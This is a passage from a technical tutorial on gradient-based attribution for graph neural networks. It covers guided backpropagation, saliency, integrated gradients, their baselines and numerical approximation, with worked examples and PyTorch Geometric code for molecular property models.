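The other two methods change the backward pass at every ReLU. Let $z$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and $g$ the gradient that arrives at its output on the way back. The methods differ in what they pass on:

| Method | Passes $g$ back if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $z > 0$ | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $g > 0$ | 0 |
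| Deconvolution | $g > 0$, whatever $z$ is | 0 |

Captum implements both rules with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls during the backward pass. The final scores can still be negative, because the backward pass reaches the first layer's weights after the last ReLU. Captum doesn't take the absolute value of the scores or multiply them by the input, so an atom can again receive scores for elements it doesn't have.

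Dropping negative gradients removes evidence against the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, and raising $x_2$ to 2 lowers it to 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is −1, but both methods return 0 because they set the −1 to zero at the ReLU around $x_2$. In a molecule, an atom that lowers the "toxic" logit can disappear from the explanation in the same way.

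The result can also depend on how a programmer wrote the model. The function in the three-node example has two forms that are equal for every value of $s$:

$$F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = s - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

The gradient that reaches the ReLU is −1 in both forms, so both methods discard it. The first form depends on $s$ only through the ReLU, so every node scores 0, even at $s = 0.7$, where the true gradient is 1. In the second form, the separate term $s$ contributes a gradient of 1, so every node scores 1, even at $s = 2.5$, where the true gradient is 0.

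Both methods can fail in GNN code because Captum attaches its hooks only to ReLUs that are modules of the class `torch.nn.ReLU`. If the model calls `F.relu` instead, Captum sets no hooks, and both methods return the ordinary signed gradient. The same happens with other activation functions, such as leaky ReLU. Captum prints its warning about setting hooks on ReLU activations before it looks for any, so the warning doesn't confirm that the hooks exist. If the result is identical to that of `Saliency` with `abs=False`, the hooks probably had no effect.

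According to Captum, both methods were designed for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. They can hide negative evidence, and their scores can change with how the model is coded, so there is little reason to prefer them to the signed gradient for a GNN.

### Explaining a probability

For a binary classifier, the model usually turns its logit $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the probability is

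$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 at $z = 0$, where $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.0025 at $z = 6$, where $p$ is about 0.998. It multiplies the gradient of every input in the graph equally, so the inputs within one graph rank the same whether the gradient is taken of the probability or the logit.

Comparisons between graphs can change depending on whether the gradient is taken of the logit or the probability. Suppose an atom in molecule A has a logit gradient of 0.5, and an atom in molecule B has one of 5. If A has a logit of 0 and B has a logit of 6, the atoms' scores are 0.125 and about 0.012 when the gradient is taken of the probability. B's atom affects the logit ten times as strongly but gets about a tenth of the score. Averaging these scores over a dataset would mostly reflect the molecules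 the model was unsure about, and a fixed threshold for "important" would miss atoms in the molecules it classified most confidently.

In PyTorch's default 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit reaches about 17, so every gradient becomes exactly 0 and even the ranking is lost. Log-probabilities don't solve the problem for confident predictions, because their factor is $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $z = 0$ but again about 0.0025 at $z = 6$.

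For binary models in PyG, saliency gives the same scores for "toxic" as for "not toxic" unless the user declares the task as regression. The gradients of the two class columns, $1-p$ and $p$, differ only in sign, and Captum takes the absolute value by default.

With several logits and a softmax, the effect is no longer a common factor:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

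The sum subtracts an input's average effect on all the classes, which can change how the inputs rank. In the earlier model, the "toxic" logit is 3 and the "harmless" logit is 1. If one atom has a gradient of 1 for both logits, and another has 0.5 for "toxic" and −0.5 for "harmless", the first atom ranks higher for the "toxic" logit. But the first atom scores 0 for the "toxic" probability, because raising both logits equally leaves that probability unchanged, while the second scores about 0.105.

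A mean readout also divides every score in a graph by the graph's number of nodes. All else being equal, an atom in a 40-atom molecule gets half the gradient of an atom in a 20-atom one, whichever output the user explains.

### Distance and the shape of the graph

In a GNN with several layers, the gradient from the target back to another node travels along edges, one step per layer. For a linear GNN, He and Mishne write the gradient of the output at node $v$ with respect to the features of node $u$ as a sum over all walks from $u$ to $v$ that take one step per layer. Each walk contributes the product of the derivatives along its steps. Unlike a path, a walk can revisit a node, and it can stay in place for a step if the layer includes the node itself.

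A small model shows what this does to the scores. The target has nine neighbours, and each neighbour has eight further neighbours of its own, which makes 72 outer nodes. There are no other edges among these 82 nodes. Every node has one feature, and the model has two layers. In each layer, a node takes the average over itself and its neighbours. For the target and for each of its neighbours that average runs over ten nodes, so each step of a walk contributes a factor of 1/10 and each two-step walk contributes 0.01. All learned weights equal 1. Counting the walks gives the gradients:

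| Node | Walks to the target | Gradient | Total for all such nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10: stay twice, or go out to one of nine neighbours and back | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each of 9 neighbours | 2: stay and then move, or move and then stay | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Each of 72 outer nodes | 1: through the neighbour between them | 0.01 | 0.72 |

Saliency scores the target ten times as high as an outer node, although the model applies the same rule to every node. Training couldn't change this ratio, because in a linear model that applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours, changing the weights multiplies all three gradients by the same number.

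The score depends on more than distance. If an outer node were connected to two of the neighbours, and all the averages still ran over ten nodes, it would have two walks and a gradient of 0.02, the same as a direct neighbour. In a chain of three atoms with the target at one end, the same two-layer model gives the atom at the far end a gradient of $1/2 \times 1/3 \approx 0.17$. This is about 17 times the score of an outer node in the first graph, though both are two steps from the target.

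The ranking also depends on the type of averaging. If the outer nodes have no other neighbours, each has degree 2 counting its self-loop, and the GCN layer's normalisation gives it a gradient of $\frac{1}{\sqrt{10 \cdot 10}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{10 \cdot 2}} \approx 0.022$. The direct neighbours stay at 0.02, so the more distant nodes now rank slightly higher.

Graph-level predictions have no target node, but the shape of the graph still affects the scores. In the earlier chain of three atoms, with one averaging layer, a mean readout and all weights equal to 1, the middle atom appears in three averages and each end atom in two. The gradients are about 0.44 for the middle atom and 0.28 for each end atom, so the middle atom has a higher saliency score even before the model is trained.

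Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) generalised this in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They define the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ as the sum of the absolute derivatives of $x$'s final vector with respect to $y$'s input features, divided by the total over all nodes. This is close to saliency but covers the whole final vector instead of one output. They then consider a random walk that starts at $x$ and picks each next node uniformly from the current node and its neighbours. For a GCN with $k$ averaging layers, they prove that the expected influence of each node equals the probability that a $k$-step walk ends there. In the model above, those probabilities are exactly 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01.

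The proof assumes that every route through the network's ReLUs is active with the same probability. There is no reason to expect this in a trained network, which learns to respond to some features and ignore others. Xu and colleagues compared influence in trained GCNs with random walks on a few example nodes and found similar patterns. This supports the theorem as an approximation but doesn't show how far an individual node can depart from it. Models that learn to weight some neighbours more, such as graph attention networks, correspond to biased walks. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the walk more likely to stay at its current node.

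The result also implies that saliency can fail to single out nodes in a densely connected part of a graph. A random walk there spreads almost evenly over all n nodes in O(log n) steps, so a GNN with that many layers would have nearly equal gradients for all of them. In a tree-like part, the walk spreads slowly and the gradients stay concentrated near the target. The same model can therefore give very different explanations for two nodes in the same social network because one is in the dense core and the other is at the edge.

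GNNs themselves have a related limit called over-squashing. The number of nodes that can influence a node's vector can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the vector's size stays fixed. Information from distant nodes then has little effect on the output, so the output's derivatives with respect to those nodes' features are typically very small.

### What a small gradient means

These saliency scores accurately measure the model's sensitivity. In the two-layer model, raising an outer node's feature by 1 raises the output by exactly 0.01, so a method that gave a higher score would be unfaithful. If distant atoms barely affect a trained model, a user should know it, whatever the cause.

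A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned from the data to weight an atom's chemistry more heavily. In the example, one atom scores 0.02 and another 0.01 only because the number of walks differs, and the gap would be the same with untrained weights. Distant nodes can also have a large combined effect, even though each has a small gradient. If all 72 outer features rise by 1 together, the output rises by 0.72, compared with 0.10 when only the target's own feature rises by 1.

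For a node-level prediction, a user can check how much of a saliency ranking the graph's shape explains by computing the random-walk probabilities, which need only the edge list and the number of layers. If one atom has ten times the saliency of another and also ten times the walk probability, the user learns little from the difference in saliency about what the model learned. A large difference in saliency between two atoms with similar walk probabilities is more informative, because it must come from the learned weights or the atoms' surroundings.

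## How integrated gradients are computed

Plain gradients are all 0 in the three-node example because the complete graph lies on a flat stretch. IG also uses gradients from the rest of the way between a baseline and the input. For an output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

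The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the integration path. At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the actual graph. At $\alpha = 0.5$ every feature is halfway between its baseline and actual values, so with a baseline of zeros a nitrogen atom has 0.5 for its nitrogen feature. The integral is the average gradient along this path. With a zero baseline, any feature whose value is 0 scores 0, as it does with input × gradient.

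### Why the scores add up

Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the path. All the inputs move at once, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

where the derivatives are those at position $\alpha$. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives the IG scores. Therefore

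$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. Its proof requires $F$ to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition.

Some graph layers can make the model's output discontinuous. A top-k pooling layer ranks the nodes, keeps the best $k$ and drops the rest, so the output can jump when one node overtakes another along the path. The gradients on either side of the jump don't reflect it, so the scores miss the correct total by the size of the jump, however many gradients IG uses.

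In the three-node example, take the node features as inputs and zeros as the baseline. At position $\alpha$ the features are $0.5\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so $s = 2.5\alpha$. $F$ stops rising when $s$ reaches 1, at $\alpha = 0.4$. Each feature's gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the scores are

$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2, \qquad 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4, \qquad 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$$

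They sum to 1, which equals $F(x) - F(x') = 1 - 0$. All the credit comes from the first 40% of the path. Trained networks can behave similarly. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examined an image classifier in which most of the rise in the logit came in the first third of the path.

A neighbour's score of 0.4 is its share of the total change in $F$ from the baseline to the complete graph. The score doesn't correspond to any single change to the graph. Removing that neighbour from the complete graph changes $F$ by 0, and adding it to the baseline raises $F$ by 1.

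Captum's reference page *Integrated Gradients* describes the option `multiply_by_inputs=False`, which leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and returns only the average gradient. In the example, all three nodes would then score 0.4, and completeness would no longer hold. `CaptumExplainer` can't set this option because PyG passes the user's arguments to the `attribute` function, but this option is an argument to the constructor.

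### What the axioms guarantee on a graph

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, properties they think any attribution method should have. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a claim such as "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a dataset or architecture. The axioms therefore hold for any GNN that meets the conditions of the proofs, but several of them guarantee less on a graph than their names suggest.

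**Sensitivity**, which plain gradients violate, follows from completeness: if only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature scores 0 and that one gets the whole difference. But a molecule differs from a zero baseline in many features at once, 40 of them for 20 atoms in the WOMBAT encoding. The axiom then doesn't apply, and a feature that matters can still score 0. Consider

$$F = x_1(x_2 - 0.5)$$

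with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a zero baseline. $F$ is 0.5, and setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to 0. The gradient for $x_1$ at position $\alpha$ is $\alpha - 0.5$, which is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second. Its average is 0, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ gets the whole 0.5. A GNN can compute something like this when an atom raises the output next to one kind of neighbour and lowers it next to another.

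A second part of the axiom, also called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any feature that $F$ doesn't depend on. An atom therefore scores exactly 0 if it is too far from the target for message passing to connect them. But a feature that $F$ does depend on can also score 0, as the example shows.

**Implementation invariance** means that two models with the same output for every input get the same scores. IG gives the scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for both ways of writing the three-node model, while guided backpropagation gives different scores for each. As with plain gradients, the axiom doesn't cover models that agree only on real molecules, because IG's path passes through fractional atoms. It also doesn't guarantee matching scores for two encodings of the same molecule, such as one with hydrogens as nodes and one with hydrogens as a count.

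**Linearity** means that if a model is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. A user can therefore explain the average logit of five models by averaging their scores, or the "toxic" logit minus the "harmless" logit by subtracting the harmless scores from the toxic ones. But the axiom doesn't help with joint effects. If $F = x_1x_2$ and both inputs are 1, each scores 0.5, just as it would in $F = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, even though neither input has any effect without the other in the first model and each contributes on its own in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address interactions between features.

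**Symmetry** requires two inputs to receive the same score if they can be swapped without changing $F$ and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The two neighbours in the running example meet these conditions, as do two hydrogens on the same carbon if the encoding represents them as nodes. Two nitrogens in different parts of a molecule usually don't, because the edges around them differ.

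Symmetry is also the argument for a straight path. Scores computed along a curve from the baseline to the input, or by switching on one feature after another, would still satisfy the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. Later papers gave counterexamples to some uniqueness claims about IG and re-established uniqueness from different axioms.

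Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry. Shapley values, which PyG users can estimate with `ShapleyValueSampling`, average over every order in which the features could be switched on. In the running example, they are about 0.167 for the target and 0.417 for each neighbour, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for IG. Both methods give the neighbours equal values, and both sets of values sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a function of two inputs and say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

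### Identical scores in a screening network

The drug-screening GNN mentioned earlier, in which several atoms had identical scores, comes from the paper that introduced IG. Each atom had a one-hot code for its element, and each pair of atoms had features giving either their bond type or their distance in the graph. Bonds were therefore numerical inputs with their own scores, unlike in a PyG edge list. The baseline set all atom and pair features to zero.

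Because of completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues could treat the scores as shares of the prediction. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, all other pairs contributed −3%, and the atoms' own features contributed the remaining 57%.

The identical scores appeared in W1N2, a variant of the network that used an atom's bonds but not the atoms at their other ends. A carbon with single bonds to an oxygen and a nitrogen therefore contributed exactly as much as a carbon with single bonds to two other carbons.

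The finding is good evidence for IG as a debugging tool, because the architecture confirmed it independently. Equal scores alone would have been weaker evidence, because although symmetry guarantees that interchangeable inputs score the same, inputs with different roles can also score the same by coincidence.

### Approximating the integral

Captum approximates the integral by taking the gradient at $m$ positions and forming a weighted average:

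$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The midpoint rule divides the path into $m$ equal parts, takes the gradient at the middle of each, and gives every gradient the weight $1/m$. With four steps, the positions in the running example are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first two lie before the point where $F$ flattens, at 0.4, so the average gradient is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.25. With eight steps, three positions lie before 0.4, and the sum is 0.9375.

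Captum's default is a different rule, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places the positions closer together near both ends of the path and weights them unequally. The other options are the midpoint rule, left and right endpoints, and trapezoids. These are the results for the running example:

| Rule | Steps | Average gradient | Sum of scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
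| Midpoint | 8 | 0.375 | 0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 50 | 0.407 | 1.018 | +0.018 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 200 | 0.399 | 0.997 | −0.003 |

Captum's guide *Integrated Gradients* (not the reference page of the same title) recommends Gauss–Legendre as the rule that "approximates the fastest". It is extremely accurate for smooth functions, but it loses most of that advantage on ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The midpoint rule is exact at 50 steps only by luck, because the jump at 0.4 falls on the boundary between two of the 50 parts.

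Two examples in the same guide show how the error depends on where the jump falls. In the first, a ReLU switches on exactly halfway along the path. Gauss–Legendre positions are symmetric about the middle, so half the weight falls on each side and the reported error is only about 0.00001. In the second, the ReLU switches on a third of the way along, and the error is 0.0057, nearly 500 times as large, even though the example uses 100 steps.

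Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% in most of their applications, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly non-linear. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives the usual range as 20 to 1,000. A GNN's depth, activation functions and baseline all affect how many jumps the path crosses, so a step count that worked for another model is only a starting point.

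### Reading the convergence delta

Completeness gives the correct total without any integration, since it takes only two runs of the model to compute $F(x)$ and $F(x')$. Captum defines the convergence delta as

$$\delta = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

A positive delta means the computed scores add up to more than they should. The last column of the table above shows the delta. With PyG's wrapper, Captum returns one delta for the whole graph. If the run scores both node features and edges, the delta covers their combined total.

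The delta has the units of the output, so its size means little unless compared with $F(x) - F(x')$. A delta of 0.02 is negligible if the logit rises by 4 between the baseline and the input, but 40% of the change if the logit rises by 0.05.

If a large delta doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows, the cause may be a jump in the output, as with top-k pooling, or dropout that is still active. Dropout, which is meant for training, switches off random parts of the network, so each run computes a slightly different function. Calling `model.eval()` turns it off.

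A small delta can hide errors that cancel. Take

$$F = \min(a, 0.4) + \min(b, 0.6)$$

with $a = b = 1$ and a zero baseline. The correct scores are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$. With four midpoint steps both come out as 0.5, because two of the four positions lie before 0.4 and the same two lie before 0.6. The sum is exactly 1 and the delta is 0, yet the calculation has turned a clear ranking into a tie. A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores or their order change.

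Even when every score is accurate, the delta shows only that Captum computed the integral correctly, not that the explanation is faithful to the model. Shapley values add up to the same total, $F(x) - F(x')$, so they would also have a delta of 0. So would a rule that gave the whole difference to the first atom in the file, or accurate IG from a badly chosen baseline.

### The cost of each step

A GPU processes a batch of steps for a small image in little more time than a single step. PyG runs the steps one at a time, so its run time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Explaining 10,000 molecules with 200 steps each takes two million pairs of forward and backward passes, or nearly three hours at 5 milliseconds per pair.

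Extra GPUs don't help much with this setup. Captum can divide a batch among several GPUs, which let Kokhlikyan and colleagues cut the time for 2,990 steps on one image from 41.6 seconds on one GPU to 15.1 seconds on eight, but a batch that holds a single graph can't be divided. Captum's advice for large inputs is to process the steps in smaller batches, which saves memory but takes longer. PyG's setting is the extreme case, with one graph per batch.

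The limit comes from the wrapper and not from graphs themselves. PyG's usual batching, which joins separate graphs into one, also works for the copies along an integration path. This function uses it for node features, with the midpoint rule:

```python
import torch
from torch_geometric.data import Batch, Data

def batched_ig(model, x, x_base, edge_index, target, steps=200):
    alphas = (torch.arange(steps) + 0.5) / steps
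    copies = Batch.from_data_list([
        Data(x=x_base + a * (x - x_base), edge_index=edge_index)
        for a in alphas
    ])
    copies.x.requires_grad_()
    out = model(copies.x, copies.edge_index, copies.batch)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(out[:, target].sum(), copies.x)
    return (x - x_base) * grad.view(steps, *x.shape).mean(dim=0)
```

Here `x_base` has the same shape as `x`, without the leading dimension that Captum needs. Summing the outputs of the copies does not change the gradients, because each copy's features affect only its own output. The model must be in evaluation mode, since batch normalisation would otherwise make each copy's output depend on the other copies.

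Users of other graph libraries have to arrange the steps themselves. In the DGL forum thread *Some questions about dgl&captum*, a script passes the node table to Captum without a leading dimension and sets `internal_batch_size` to the number of nodes, so that each batch holds one step. This can give correct scores, but the delta would not be usable, because Captum would treat each node as an example with its own delta, and completeness holds only for the total over all nodes.

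### What 256 steps achieved in MolLedger

*MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy and time on a molecular GNN. The paper proposes a model that predicts drug properties, such as solubility, as a sum of built-in atom scores. For comparison, Ji trained an ordinary GNN with four message-passing layers and a pooled readout, and explained it with IG and several other methods. The IG path started from a graph with the same structure but all-zero atom embeddings. Ji's "exactness gap" for IG is the absolute value of the convergence delta.

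More steps made the gap smaller but the run time longer. Ji chose 256 steps to make IG's attributions more exact, although IG then took more than twice as long as every other explanation method except WISP, which swaps each atom for other elements. The average gap over test molecules still ranged from 0.08 to 0.57 across eleven properties. For logD, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water, it was 0.23, more than half of the model's average prediction error of 0.40.

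Ji then looked at pairs of molecules that differ in one fragment. A useful explanation should attribute the difference between the two predictions to the fragment that changed. In one pair, a fragment that attracts water was replaced by one that repels it, and the logD rose. IG gave negative scores to both fragments, which does not explain the rise.

Ji also compared the change in the fragments' total score with the measured change in the property. These are the average errors for three of the properties:

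| Property | IG's exactness gap | Error of the model's predicted change | Error of the change according to IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| logD | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Kinetic solubility | 0.57 | 0.72 | 2.28 |
| Aqueous solubility | 0.08 | 0.31 | 4.01 |

Aqueous solubility had the smallest exactness gap of the eleven properties and the largest error in the explained change, at 4.01. That error isn't a pure measure of faithfulness, because it compares the scores with laboratory measurements and assumes that the effect of a swap stays within the fragment. But the model's own predictions of the change were off by only 0.31, so a weak model can't account for the error.

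The baseline probably accounts for part of it. Two molecules in a pair usually differ in structure, so their all-zero baseline graphs do too. The model can give those baselines different predictions, and by completeness that difference enters the molecules' scores even if the integration is exact.

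## Choosing a baseline for a graph

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the model's output for the input, $F(x)$, and its output for the baseline, $F(x')$. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes this as a contrastive question about which features make the model predict A for the input rather than B, its prediction for the baseline. Changing the baseline changes B, so the same model and graph can produce a different ranking of features.

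The table shows four baselines applied to the three-node example, where the target's feature is 0.5 and each neighbour's is 1. "Average gradient" is the share of the path on which $F$ is still rising.

| Baseline for target and neighbours | $F(x')$ | Average gradient | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
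| −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |

In the second row, the baseline keeps the target's own value, so $s = 0.5 + 2\alpha$, which reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path. The target scores 0 because it doesn't differ from its baseline. In the third row, the baseline already has $s = 1.5$, so the whole path lies on the flat stretch and every score is 0. The last row has the same baseline output as the first but reverses the ranking.

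Completeness holds in every row, so the convergence delta can't show which baseline to prefer. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $F = x_1x_2$ from the previous section. Its two inputs score 0.5 each against a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 against (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid, each for its own baseline.

### What zero means for an atom

Zero is Captum's default baseline and the most common choice. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that this choice is reasonable, although arbitrary, because an input of zeros often gives an output near zero, even when the network has biases. If the network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, the output is exactly zero for every class.

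With one-hot features, a row of zeros represents an atom of no element. In the WOMBAT encoding, the atom also has no hydrogen count, which is different from a count of zero. No training molecule contains such an atom, so the model's output for it is an extrapolation.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same problem in text models, where a vector of zeros is not a word. They defend the zero baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a completely unimportant word. For atoms, the first layer learns a vector for each element, much as a text model does for each word. Their argument applies only if training also gives unimportant elements short vectors. With only a handful of elements, most of which affect the prediction, there may be no unimportant ones.

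With a zero baseline, IG scores can also change when the model's predictions don't, as input × gradient scores can. In the earlier linear model, with weights of 0.1 for carbon, 0.6 for nitrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, subtracting 0.6 from every weight and adding 0.6 to the bias lowers a nitrogen atom's score from 0.6 to 0 without changing the prediction for any real atom.

If the baseline is a carbon atom instead, the scores in the nitrogen's row sum to $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ in the original model and $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$ in the altered one. The split no longer affects the total because both atoms' element codes add up to 1, so any baseline whose code adds up to 1 would work. The individual scores still change, so only the row's total is reliable.

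A zero baseline is a problem for numerical features because zero can be a real value. A formal charge of 0 means a neutral atom. Standardising a feature, which subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, makes 0 the feature's average value. With a zero baseline, both values get an attribution of 0, however much the model relies on them.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts health risks. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, yet a zero baseline would give it no credit for a prediction of high risk. Values close to the baseline also tend to get small scores. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that attribution maps with a black baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

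### Structure that stays in the baseline

A baseline that changes only the node features leaves the edges in place, so the model's biases still propagate along them. Suppose every atom is a carbon with the single feature $x_v = 1$. The first layer computes $h_v = 0.2x_v + 0.1$ for each atom. The second sums $h$ over each atom and its neighbours, and the readout sums the results over all atoms. The table compares propane, a chain of three carbons, with cyclopropane, a ring of three, both without their hydrogens.

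| | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Output with all features at 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Scores of the three atoms | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Sum of scores | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The ring has one more bond, which raises the output by 0.6. Of this, 0.2 is a difference between the baseline outputs, so it isn't attributed to any atom. The other 0.4 is attributed to the two atoms that the bond connects, although their features are the same in both molecules. The scores would show that two carbons had become more important, but not that the bond was the reason.

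Some graph datasets have no node features, so people commonly give every node the constant 1. Any difference between two predictions is then due to structure, which the feature scores can reflect only indirectly, as in the ring. A baseline taken from the data doesn't help, because the mean and every sampled node are also 1. The input and the baseline are then identical, so all scores are 0.

The same problem affects comparisons between molecules, such as Ji's matched pairs. One of Ji's measures was how much of the change in scores fell on the part the two molecules share. This measure leaves out the difference between the baseline outputs, which belongs neither to the shared part nor to the swapped fragment. Anyone comparing two molecules should therefore report the baseline output $F(x')$ for each, next to the scores.

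Edge scores need their own baseline, and removing all the edges changes the graph's degree statistics, as *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) points out.

### Means and sampled atoms

A user can use the dataset mean instead of zeros as the baseline. If 70% of the atoms are carbon, 10% nitrogen and 20% oxygen, the mean element code is (0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0), and the user only has to repeat this row for every atom. In the linear model above, this average atom contributes 0.31, so the nitrogen's row of attributions sums to $0.6 - 0.31 = 0.29$.

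The mean feature vector doesn't describe a real atom either, and it lies closer to common elements than to rare ones. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0.3 for the carbon position of a carbon atom but 0.9 for the nitrogen position of a nitrogen atom, so with equal gradients the nitrogen position gets three times the score. The positions for other elements also receive scores, since their baseline values are no longer 0.

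For images, another training image can serve as the baseline. This doesn't work for molecules, because a molecule with 25 atoms can't be subtracted from one with 20, and even when the sizes match, the order of the atoms is arbitrary. A user can instead keep the graph's structure and use the features of a randomly drawn training atom as each node's baseline. Each node's features are then valid on their own, but the molecule as a whole may not be, for example if an oxygen ends up with four bonds. A single draw is also unreliable, because 70% of the carbons would get a carbon as their baseline and score 0 for their element.

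Other image baselines translate poorly to one-hot codes:

- **Maximum distance** moves each feature as far as its valid range allows. It turns nitrogen, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), into (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), an atom of four elements at once. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline still contains a lot of information about the input.
- **Uniform noise** gives an atom random amounts of every element. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* calls such noise an unseen outlier that is no more meaningful than zeros.
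- **Blurring** would replace an atom's features with an average over its neighbours. In images it favours pixels that differ from those around them, and on a graph it would probably favour atoms unlike their neighbours.

### Expected gradients

Averaging over many sampled baselines reduces the dependence on any one draw. Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues present as an extension of IG, use a distribution $D$ of baselines:

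$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample consists of one random baseline and one random position on its path, so no baseline needs a full IG calculation. The exact scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. If $D$ represents typical inputs, the scores explain why this prediction differs from a typical one.

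If each baseline feature in the three-node example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are eight possible baselines, and only (0, 0, 0) has an output below 1. The other seven give scores of 0, so the expected gradients are one eighth of the zero-baseline scores, or 0.025, 0.05 and 0.05. They sum to 0.125, which is the difference between the graph's output of 1 and the average baseline output of 0.875.

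The example also shows why the method needs many samples. Seven eighths of them contribute nothing, and the rest contribute only if they come from the first 40% of the path, so only about one sample in 20 contributes. Sturmfels and colleagues likewise found that expected gradients need more samples than IG to converge.

PyG's wrapper rejects `GradientShap`, Captum's method for using a distribution of baselines, so the function below computes expected gradients for node features without it. Each row of `pool` holds the features of one atom from the training set.

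```python
import torch
from torch_geometric.data import Batch, Data

def expected_gradients(model, x, pool, edge_index, target, samples=500):
    copies, diffs = [], []
    for _ in range(samples):
        rows = torch.randint(len(pool), (len(x),))
        x_base = pool[rows]             # a real atom for each node
        diff = x - x_base
        copies.append(Data(x=x_base + torch.rand(1) * diff,
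                           edge_index=edge_index))
        diffs.append(diff)
    batch = Batch.from_data_list(copies)
    batch.x.requires_grad_()
    out = model(batch.x, batch.edge_index, batch.batch)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(out[:, target].sum(), batch.x)
    return (torch.stack(diffs) * grad.view(samples, *x.shape)).mean(dim=0)
```

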